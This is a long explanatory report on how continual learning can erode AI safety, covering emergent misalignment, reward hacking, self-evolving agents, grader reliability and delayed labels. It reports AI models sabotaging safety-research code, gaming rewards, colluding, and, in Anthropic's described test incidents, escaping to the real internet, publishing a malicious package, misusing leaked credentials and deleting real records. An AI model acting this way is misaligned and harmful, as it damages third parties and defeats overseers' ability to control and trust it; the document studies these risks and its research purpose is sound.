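A general model may seldom need the behaviour it has lost. If one request in a million is for help with a dangerous pathogen, and the model's refusal rate on such requests falls from 99 to 50 percent, only about one answer in every two million changes, and the people who get the dangerous help won't complain. Measures of ordinary performance wouldn't reveal the change either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that models with very different refusal behaviour had similar scores on the three tasks. *Evolutionary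 Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends measuring capability and safety separately.

Regular safety tests would help, but they may give little warning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a finding by Peng and colleagues that aligned models sit in a "safety basin", a region of possible weights where safety hardly changes until it collapses abruptly at the edge. A model could therefore pass a long series of tests with steady scores, then fail badly after one more small update. This differs from a slow decline in which each loss is too small to block a release.

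### When one safety fix undoes another

Safety updates can interfere with each other too. In *Patching LLM Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to repair Llama-2-7B, an open model, with "patches". Each patch is a string of 50 learned vectors that the software puts before the user's prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors, which contain about 0.003 percent as many numbers as the model's weights.

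The first patch reduced toxic language. For 120 prompts chosen to provoke it, the researchers sampled 25 answers each and counted a prompt as a failure if any answer was toxic. The unpatched model failed on all of them, and the patched one on 43 percent. They then trained the same patch to reduce gender bias, and after that to refuse harmful requests. The last stage raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 10 to 94 percent. But by then the failure rate on the toxicity prompts had risen to 85 percent, erasing about three quarters of the original gain.

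Having only 50 vectors to hold three lessons can't be the whole explanation. If it were, we could infer little from the result about a model with billions of adjustable weights. But Arif and colleagues also tried giving each risk its own patch and using all three together. The toxicity patch stayed intact, yet the toxic rate still rose to 93 percent because the later patches changed how the model behaved with the first one in place.

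The experiment covers one small model and uses a strict measure of failure. It is still useful to developers who fix problems as they arise, because it shows that the newest fix can test very well even when an older fix has stopped working.

### Agents that change only their memory

A developer could try to avoid these problems by freezing the weights and letting an agent learn through saved notes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved lessons from them. Before each new task, the software added up to three relevant lessons to the prompt.

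The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. On three benchmarks, all seven models carried out more of these tasks with the saved lessons than without. On BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser, the share completed rose from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o. Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. In that comparison, GPT-4o completed 38 percent with the extra instructions and 51 percent with the lessons, so the content of the lessons was evidently responsible for the increase.

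Most of the lessons described how to get something done, and few described when to stop. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that this bias towards acting explained most of them. In a minority, the agent had become more competent rather than less cautious, because the lesson had mainly fixed its formatting and so let it finish a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse more harmless tasks.

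Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, also kept the weights frozen while the agents learned. They first trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to use a coding tool on maths problems. Then they gave each version easy problems, put its record of choices and rewards into its prompt, and tested it on hard problems. They deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for working without it, and awarded 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. A correct answer on an easy problem therefore scored 1.0 points without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, using the tool raised the expected score if it increased the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

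The models applied what they had learned on easy problems to hard ones. After five rounds, tool use by the version trained with reinforcement learning had fallen from 57.3 to 17.2 percent, and its accuracy on hard problems from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. The original model, which had no special training in tool use, ended at 50.3 percent, so the five rounds had more than cancelled the benefit of that training.

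Choosing a calculator involves little moral judgment, so "alignment" overstates what these models lost. In a second experiment, which came closer to a moral test, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude, and collusion benefited them only if enough of them joined in. When the plan needed two or four agents, it often succeeded, and collusion spread even among models trained to avoid it. When it needed six or eight, early failures made the agents less likely to collude. Experience weakened the training where breaking the rule was rewarded, which suggests that the design of the environment matters as much as the initial training.

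Stronger models may resist this kind of drift better. In Kicker's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report from the maker of a health assistant, researchers tested two deliberately riskier sets of instructions without changing the models' weights. On the open model Qwen3-14B, violations rose from 21 in 140 runs to 39 with one set and 55 with the other. On GPT-5.6 Sol, neither set caused more than one violation. But the researchers fixed both sets in advance, so the agents didn't develop them through experience. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) offers a better design for testing accumulated changes. An agent revises its own notes, tools and control files over a series of tasks, then takes a safety test. A failure counts only if the revisions contributed to it and an identical agent without them passes.

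Under Patel's proposal, the bias towards acting that Zhao and colleagues found could also pass from an agent's notes into its weights.

### Narrow training, broad change

Training on a narrow task can make a model forget what it learned earlier. It can also make the model behave badly in areas the training didn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

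Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the change. The most likely explanation is that secretly harming a user fits a malicious character, and the easiest way for training to produce the code was to make the model act more like that character in general. The model still refused most directly harmful requests, so a test of refusals could have missed the change.

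A developer probably wouldn't train on sabotaged code on purpose, but could reward something similar by accident. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways when tested. When asked to work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. Standard safety training on chat conversations fixed its behaviour in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

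This makes the reward hacks in Cursor's live training look more serious. Composer learned to send broken tool calls and ask needless questions, and Cursor treated both as local faults in the reward. That may be all they were, since they were much milder than cheating on a test and Cursor has reported no wider change in the model's conduct. But a developer who finds such a hack in a general model should also check unrelated behaviour, because correcting the reward may not undo what the model has already learned. Gong and colleagues rightly point out that experiments on emergent misalignment do not in themselves show drift over successive updates, so the link to continual learning is a plausible but untested inference.

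The industrial record offers almost no guidance on this question because an ad model only predicts clicks. If it learns to overrate misleading ads for diet pills, it may also overrate misleading ads for other products, but it can't give bad advice or sabotage code.

### Evidence that good behaviour can last

The experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that somebody else has written. Reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) traces the difference to how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over possible answers $y$, this is

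$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the divergence between the original and the trained model explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The researchers measured it only on the new task, yet it predicted how much performance the model had lost on old tasks.

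On-policy data seems to make reinforcement learning gentler. The model learns from its own answers, so it tends to find a solution close to what it already does, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would rarely have given. *RL's Razor* compared four training methods on science questions. The two that used on-policy data reached the same accuracy as the others with much less divergence from the original model, whether or not they also trained on examples of wrong answers.

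*Retaining by Doing* (2025) used simple bell curves to compare how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning forget. Reinforcement learning preserves old skills better when the starting model has several peaks, which is a better picture of a language model with many skills. When the starting model has one peak, supervised fine-tuning can forget less. One might expect reinforcement learning to forget more in both cases, because it tends to concentrate probability on a few good answers, while supervised fine-tuning spreads it over all the answers in the data.

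The finding is encouraging for live training, since Cursor's loop already uses on-policy reinforcement learning and the self-distillation that Patel favours is also on-policy. But on-policy training doesn't protect a safety habit that lowers the reward. If users' ratings penalise refusals, even a gentle training method will eventually remove them, because doing so raises the reward.

Some safety training also generalizes beyond its examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Training on cases that closely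 resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

If a model can learn reasons that apply in unfamiliar situations, it may need fewer separate rules that later training could erase. But the experiment measured whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and behaviour that carries over widely can still be lost in further training. Good behaviour also doesn't always carry over; in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct kind of training carried over badly. Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to what a developer can currently count on, because it describes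 the usual result, while *Teaching Claude Why* describes some of the best ones.

### Three ways to limit the damage

The simplest defence is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to each task's 5,000. In 350 of them the model should refuse a harmful request, and in the other 150 it should answer a harmless request that looks suspicious. They compared two ways of using these examples, which appear as the second and third terms of the training error:

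$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

The term $L_{\text{answers}}$ trains the model to reproduce the supplied refusals and answers. The term $L_{\text{match}}$ keeps the model's score for each possible next token close to the original model's.

Training Mistral on the supplied answers cut its compliance with harmful requests to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests by 53.4 points. The original must have complied with more than half of the harmful requests for the rate to fall that far, so this training mostly taught the model caution it didn't have before. Matching the original model's scores had much smaller effects, lowering harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raising needless refusals by 5.1. A developer who is happy with the original model would prefer matching,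 but it also preserves the original's faults.

Replay depends on the developer having examples of whatever might be lost, and even then it can fail. When Arif and colleagues trained their patch on toxicity and then bias, the toxic rate rose from 43 to 58 percent whether or not they replayed the toxicity examples.

Another defence penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly includes such a penalty, and training then maximises

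$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts $x$, where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. This discourages change in general and needs no list of behaviours to protect. The weakness is in the averaging. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 calls for a refusal and that the model's refusal rate on those prompts drops from 99 to 50 percent. Counting only the choice between refusing and complying, the divergence on such a prompt is

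$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.6$$

Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the penalty is about 0.00016. A slight change of tone in every answer could easily add a larger penalty. The penalty therefore protects common behaviour well but rare behaviour poorly, unless the developer includes enough rare prompts.

Limiting how far a model can move from its original release caps the total change, but eventually it also limits useful learning. Measuring the distance from the previous checkpoint instead leaves room to learn, but small changes can then add up without limit. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, there would be about 1,750 such changes a year.

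Only certified updates come with a proof. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start with a trained model and a requirement, such as an error rate below $\delta$ on a certain task. They then look for a region $T$ around the current weights such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

where $\phi$ measures the failure on an example. In practice the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. The researchers calculate the worst output that any combination of weights in the box could produce, and enlarge the box as far as the requirement allows. If a later update would take the weights outside, the software moves them back to the nearest point inside. The guarantee holds whatever the new data contains, even if an attacker chose it.

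However, it covers only the stated requirement, on the kind of data used to check it. Because the check uses a finite sample, there is also a margin of error. With $N$ test cases and a confidence of $1 - \beta$ (here $\beta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong), the measured worst-case failure rate has to be below the limit by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For 1,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, that is 3.9 percentage points. This is acceptable for a classifier that is allowed to fail 10 percent of the time, but of little use for a behaviour that should fail no more than once in 100,000 cases.

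Model size is the larger obstacle. The calculated bounds get looser with each layer of a network, until the early layers can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified small image classifiers and the final layers of larger systems. For language models, they froze the model and certified one added layer that classified text as hateful or harmless, or by sentiment. Each further requirement also shrinks the permitted region, because an update has to stay inside all the boxes at once. For now, a developer could use the method on a filter that screens requests to a frontier model, but not on the frontier model itself.

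## Can the industrial method work without fast, clear labels?

Replay, certified updates and live training all require the developer to know whether an answer was good. For an ad-click model, that information arrives within seconds and is unambiguous, because the label records only whether the person clicked. A research plan may take two years to succeed or fail, and if it fails, people may disagree about whether the plan or its execution was at fault. A badly drafted contract clause may do no harm for a decade, or ever, so the client may never learn that it was bad. A month-long software project can finish on time even if a different project would have been more useful.

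The industry has experience with slow labels, mostly from advertisers who care about purchases rather than clicks. But its methods depend on the true label eventually arriving in a fairly predictable way.

### Counting purchases that haven't happened yet

In advertising, a "conversion" is the action an advertiser wants after a click, such as a purchase. Olivier Chapelle notes in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) that conversions can happen up to a month after the person sees the ad. Advertisers choose how long to keep counting them, from two hours to 90 days according to *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021). Gao and Yang report in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) that about 59 percent of conversions in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day, and the rest came over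 the following weeks. A developer can train immediately and count next week's buyers as people who didn't buy, or wait 30 days for complete labels and train on stale data.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe how the Chinese video company Kuaishou handles this in its Kwai advertising system. The model trains on each click after one hour but predicts purchases over 30 days. The two rates are related by

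$$p_{\text{1 hour}} = p_{\text{30 days}} \times F$$

where $F$ is the share of the 30-day purchases that come within the first hour.

Suppose 100,000 people click on an ad for a tent and 200 of them buy it within an hour. If the developer estimates from past records that $F$ is 40 percent, it should expect $200 / 0.4 = 500$ purchases in total, with 300 still to come. A model that treated the other 99,800 people as non-buyers would underestimate the purchase rate by 60 percent.

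The correction fails if $F$ changes. Suppose the shop announces that its sale ends at midnight, so 80 percent of the same 500 buyers buy within the first hour. The developer sees 400 early purchases and predicts 1,000 in total. The developer can't tell from the first hour alone whether the ad is bringing in more buyers or the same number are buying sooner.

Kuaishou therefore keeps updating its estimate of the delays as purchases arrive, but the delays it observes can also be misleading. Suppose half of all purchases come on the day of the click and half on the next day. If yesterday's clicks lead to 100 purchases and today's to 200, today will bring 100 same-day purchases and 50 late ones. Same-day purchases will make up two thirds of today's total instead of half, only because traffic has doubled. Li and colleagues correct for this using the number of purchases the model predicted from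 clicks of each age.

The method recovers much of the performance lost to the delay. In a replay of Kuaishou's data, a model that counted every click without a purchase in the first hour as a negative scored 90.76 on AUC. The corrected model scored 91.85, and a model given every click's final outcome in advance, which is impossible in practice, scored 92.26. In a live test, the method raised revenue by 1.9 percent over the existing system. Although the model updates every hour, Li and colleagues could read the results of their eight-day test only after the 30-day window had closed for every click in it.

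### What the methods assume

Advertising companies have several ways to handle slow labels, and the simplest is to wait for them. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) found that a well-chosen waiting period beat all the more elaborate methods it tested except its own.

Another approach first counts each click as a negative, then adds it again as a positive if a purchase arrives. It uses weights to correct for the early false negatives. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that inaccurate weights hurt this method, and that such methods often assume purchase delays follow a stable pattern.

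Developers can also split the waiting period. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divide it into buckets, which might be the first day, the rest of the week and the rest of the month. For each bucket $b$, the model predicts the chance $h_b$ of a purchase given that none has come earlier. The chance of a purchase at any time is then

$$p = 1 - \prod_{b=1}^{B}(1 - h_b)$$

One day after a click, that click can train the first-day prediction with a label that is certain. The model counts a missing purchase as a negative for a time bucket only after that bucket has closed, so its prediction for the end of the month still relies on old clicks.

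All these methods need a deadline after which a label can be treated as final. According to *Display advertising* (2017), Chapelle's original model assumes that almost no conversions come after the window closes and that conversions are never reversed. Neither assumption holds for open-ended work. A contract has no date after which its clauses are safe, and a research result that looked like a success in March may fail to replicate in October. The methods also need many finished cases of the same kind to estimate the delay. A shop can estimate it from thousands of earlier tent buyers, but a company may never run the same month-long project twice.

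Delay is also a bigger problem for an agent than for a click predictor, because reinforcement learning works best with on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current model. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a label that takes 30 days arrives 144 checkpoints after the one that generated the data.

A developer can predict the late outcome from an early sign, such as whether the person puts the tent in a shopping basket, instead of waiting for it. *DMRL* (2026) describes this as a separate line of industrial work. The developer needs past cases in which both the early sign and the outcome are known, and has to assume that the link between them will last. That assumption is reasonable when a model only predicts purchases, but much weaker when an agent is trained to produce the early sign, as Meta found when its chatbot learned to say goodbye.

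Abuse teams often have no label to wait for, so they have people review a random sample. If reviewers find 20 harmful messages in 1,000, the true rate is probably between about 1.1 and 2.9 percent. Random review carries over to agents more easily than the other methods because it needs no deadline. It assumes a reviewer can recognize bad work by looking at it, which is realistic for spam but often not for a research plan.

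### What users' reactions leave out

*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) notes that agent users' votes, comments and decisions to keep code each capture only part of their experience.

Much of the rest never reaches the developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The logs recorded a resolution for only 9 percent of these episodes. If a programmer silently deletes the agent's code, no episode is recorded. If a conversation stops, the user may be satisfied or may have given up.

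Cursor partly avoids this problem by checking whether the agent's edits stay in the code. But *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that surviving code is good code. It studied almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them, and found that 59 percent of the code agents produced was committed, meaning saved to the project. The share was 65 percent in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, and 56 percent where agent and programmer wrote it together. Yet code from the first group introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code, according to an automated scanner.

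Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep more code in these sessions because they check it less. If so, a reward for surviving code would partly reward a lack of checking. The figures don't prove this, since the two kinds of session may also involve different projects, but they make survival look like a poor measure of safety.

Corrections are more informative than approval. In *Continual Learning*, Karanam calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "incredibly noisy" because programmers tend to accept everything an agent does and discover the damage five commits later. He prefers edits, undos and retries as feedback. Karanam co-founded Trajectory, which sells tools for learning from such data, but there is independent evidence that corrections help.

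Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions and asked two models to improve them. The smaller model fixed 43 percent of the errors without feedback and 78 percent with simulated user feedback. The larger model went from 86 to 96 percent. Feedback from real conversations also helped, although the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with human checks for those conversations.

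Another model classified only 48 percent of the real feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A recommender could store that preference in the user's own row, but a language model that learned it in its shared weights might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

### Graders and tests

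A developer who doesn't want to rely on users can have another model grade the work. This works well for specific questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models an agent's output and one yes-or-no criterion at a time, then compared the models' verdicts with human labels. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7 percent and the human annotators 94.5. On records of coding sessions, which were about seven times as long, the best model scored 89.4 percent and the annotators 90.5. Newer models probably do better. But Peng and colleagues first removed criteria that were matters of taste or that the evidence couldn't settle, so the test covers only work with a clear label.

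Both models and people do much worse when they have to judge overall quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper estimates that another experienced researcher would agree on 77 percent. That is a favourable estimate of human agreement, because the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the benchmark kept only judgements they felt strongly about. Even so, an expert would label nearly a quarter of the pairs differently. The researchers' judgements are also opinions, which were not checked against whether the proposals succeeded.

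The quality of a judgement also depends on how the developer asks for it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of grading legal work that, according to Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* page, came from the legal AI company Harvey. Comparing answers side by side ranked them far better than scoring each one against a list of criteria, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15 respectively. But single comparisons were right only about 67 percent of the time, so a good ranking requires combining many of them. In live use, an agent usually produces one answer to each request, so there is nothing to compare it with unless the developer pays for more attempts.

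A developer who uses a model to grade itself will get the worst labels on the mistakes that the model can't yet correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their larger model judge pairs of answers in which only one had fixed the planted error. It chose the corrected answer 88 percent of the time when it could also fix the error without help, and 72 percent of the time when it could fix the error only with feedback.

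This may help explain a disagreement about user feedback. Liu and colleagues found that the content of the feedback in users' follow-up messages improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to grading errors, because a grader can miss a real correction and reward better style. They show that this can happen, but not that it fully explains Liu and colleagues' result.

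Automatic tests avoid many of these problems for code. A flattering explanation can't help a program pass, and the results arrive within minutes. But a program can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. That noise was considerable, since they accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so current agents would probably do better.

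Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct programs because they check for details missing from the instructions, while others check so little that an unfinished program passes. Training on such tests would penalize some good work and teach the model to stop early on other tasks. Still, an engineer who finds a bad test can fix it for all later attempts, whereas nobody can fix a user's preference for flattery that way.

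### Would longer tasks give better labels?

Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but "crisper" as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users currently react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often, so that the user judges a complete result rather than one edit.

Fewer labels could well be enough if they are more accurate. Suppose that each label is correct with probability $a$ and that the errors are random. The number of labels needed to detect a given improvement is then roughly proportional to

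$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

This is 25 when labels are 60 percent accurate and about 1.6 when they are 90 percent accurate. One label at 90 percent accuracy is therefore as informative as 16 at 60 percent, and Cursor could benefit even if feedback became ten times rarer. The calculation doesn't apply when the errors are all in the same direction. If users consistently overlook security flaws, waiting until the end of the job won't help them notice.

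A single verdict on a long job also gives little information about which steps were good. Hints like those Cursor used with Composer 2.5 help only with mistakes the developer can locate.

The outcome of a very long task also depends on things other than the agent, such as whether the client runs out of money. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than immediate reactions. Cursor's expectation is therefore plausible for a job that takes a few hours and that the user can inspect at the end, but doubtful for one that lasts a month.

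### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm?

Even accurate labels may be too few to show that a new checkpoint is safe. If it causes a certain harm with probability $p$ per task, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

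The developer needs 30 million tasks without a case to rule out a rate above one in 10 million. A service like Cursor Tab, with 400 million requests a day, handles that many in under two hours. An agent that does a million tasks a day completes only about 208,000 in a five-hour cycle. If none of those produces a case, the developer can rule out only rates above about one in 69,000, so there could still be about 14 cases a day. An ad company can tolerate this uncertainty because one bad ad does little harm, but it is a serious problem if the agent's mistakes can't be undone.

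Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem while the model keeps changing. The agent would complete 30 million tasks in 30 days, but those tasks would be spread across 144 checkpoints. A clean record would support a conclusion about the checkpoints' average, but there would still be only five hours of evidence about the newest one.

Both the Tab and the agent figures assume that somebody recognises every harm. If the developer recognises only one in ten, the agent's clean record rules out only harm rates above one in 6,900. A model could screen every task, but if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones, it would raise about 2,080 false alarms per cycle. At a true harm rate of one in 69,000, the cycle would contain about three real cases. If people reviewed 1,000 random tasks and found no harm, they could rule out only rates above one in 333.

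### Which tasks come closest to advertising?

The industrial method is most promising where many similar cases recur, the outcome arrives by a known date, and the outcome doesn't depend on the user's impression. The table ranks some common tasks by these criteria, from the best labels to the worst.

| Task | Available label | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code with good tests | Test results within minutes, later repairs within weeks | Security flaws, code that is hard to maintain |
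| Support tickets | Whether the fault or refund went through, and whether the customer returns within weeks | Customers who give up |
| Legal drafts | The lawyer's edits within days, a dispute years later or never | Mistakes the lawyer also overlooks |
| Research plans | Reviewers' opinions within weeks, results after years | Whether a rejected plan would have worked |
| Month-long projects | The client's verdict at the end | Which decisions mattered, and what would have happened otherwise |

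Code with tests comes first because the developer gets an objective result almost immediately and can add slower evidence later. Code completion produces even more feedback, but much of it records only which suggestions a programmer accepted at a glance.

Support tickets closely resemble conversions. A company could count a ticket as solved if the customer doesn't return within 14 days, and use past tickets to estimate how many will return later. But a customer who gives up looks the same as one whose problem is solved, so a model trained on this label could learn to discourage people. The simulated booking agent that talked users out of booking did something similar. A record from outside the conversation, such as a refund reaching the customer's account, would be a safer label. Published evidence on training from ticket outcomes is scarce, so this ranking is based on how the labels work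 rather than on demonstrated results.

Legal drafting is an intermediate case. Dong and colleagues, who trained Tencent's completion model on the code that programmers ended up with, argue that the same approach would suit any work in which the user is responsible for the result. A lawyer's final version could teach a model a lot about wording and the firm's habits, but it would be a weaker guide to legal strategy, because a lawyer who accepts a poor argument leaves it in the text.

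A developer could limit live training to tasks with good labels, but the updates would still affect everything else the model does. A model that trained on code for a month could pass more tests while its research plans got worse, and the labels that would reveal the decline might not arrive for years.

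## What changes when the learner acts in the world and can reason about its training?

A late label makes an ad-click model less accurate for a while, but an agent may delete files, spend money or write to strangers before anyone judges its work. Ad-click models and recommenders ran as many identical copies, as frontier models do, but a copy could at worst rank something badly. These older models also couldn't work out how their developers scored them and adjust their behaviour to suit.

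### Restoring the weights doesn't restore the world

A recommender chooses from a list someone else drew up, so the worst it can choose is the worst item on that list. An agent composes its own actions, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page. These might make a chatbot write something misleading, but they can make an agent run code or leak data, sometimes irreversibly.

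Automated trading systems already take actions that can't be undone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers but not the eighth. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, old code on that server sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. During that time, engineers removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made the losses worse because those servers then ran the old code too. A rollback can therefore fail even in ordinary software. But Knight's program could only trade shares, so a firm could list in advance what might go wrong.

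Such a list is much harder to make for an agent, as Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents shows. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test that required it to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at its 30th action, using credentials it had found in the test. It had read that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. So it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, eventually registered with a disposable email address, and published the package after about 1,400 actions. Fifteen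 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation, but one of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised the accounts were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so its stopping may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

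Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not bring back the deleted records or make the leaked credentials secret again. The affected companies have to repair that damage themselves, and they can't start until somebody tells them.

None of these models was learning from deployment. Anthropic was testing fixed checkpoints without the cyber safeguards that come with its released models. The incidents therefore show how far an agent's actions can reach, but they provide no evidence about the effects of online learning.

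Learning could turn one such action into a habit. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One does it once and keeps no record. The other finishes its task, receives a high score and saves the workaround as a reusable skill, which a model later trained on its work may inherit. The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism requires only a score that counts finished tasks without accounting for permissions.

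Slow detection would also matter more. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January 2026 and came to light in August. If a model had learned something from that run and was updated every five hours, as Cursor's was, it would have gone through about 1,000 updates before anyone knew there was something to remove. Restoring the checkpoint from before the incident would also discard seven months of useful learning.

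### Can a model learn what its grader wants?

Google's ad-click model has no representation of the engineers who check its accuracy, so the engineers measure the same behaviour that users get. The industrial record contains many cases of people reasoning strategically about metrics. Publishers worked out what Facebook's points system rewarded, and spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter. A language model can do this kind of reasoning itself, because its training data includes descriptions of how developers train and grade models.

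A model is reward-seeking if it represents what the grader rewards and lets that guide its behaviour. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what the model believed about the grader.

They trained two copies of a model on roughly 9,200 invented documents each, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If $R$ is the share of programs that use style $f$, the measure is

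$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

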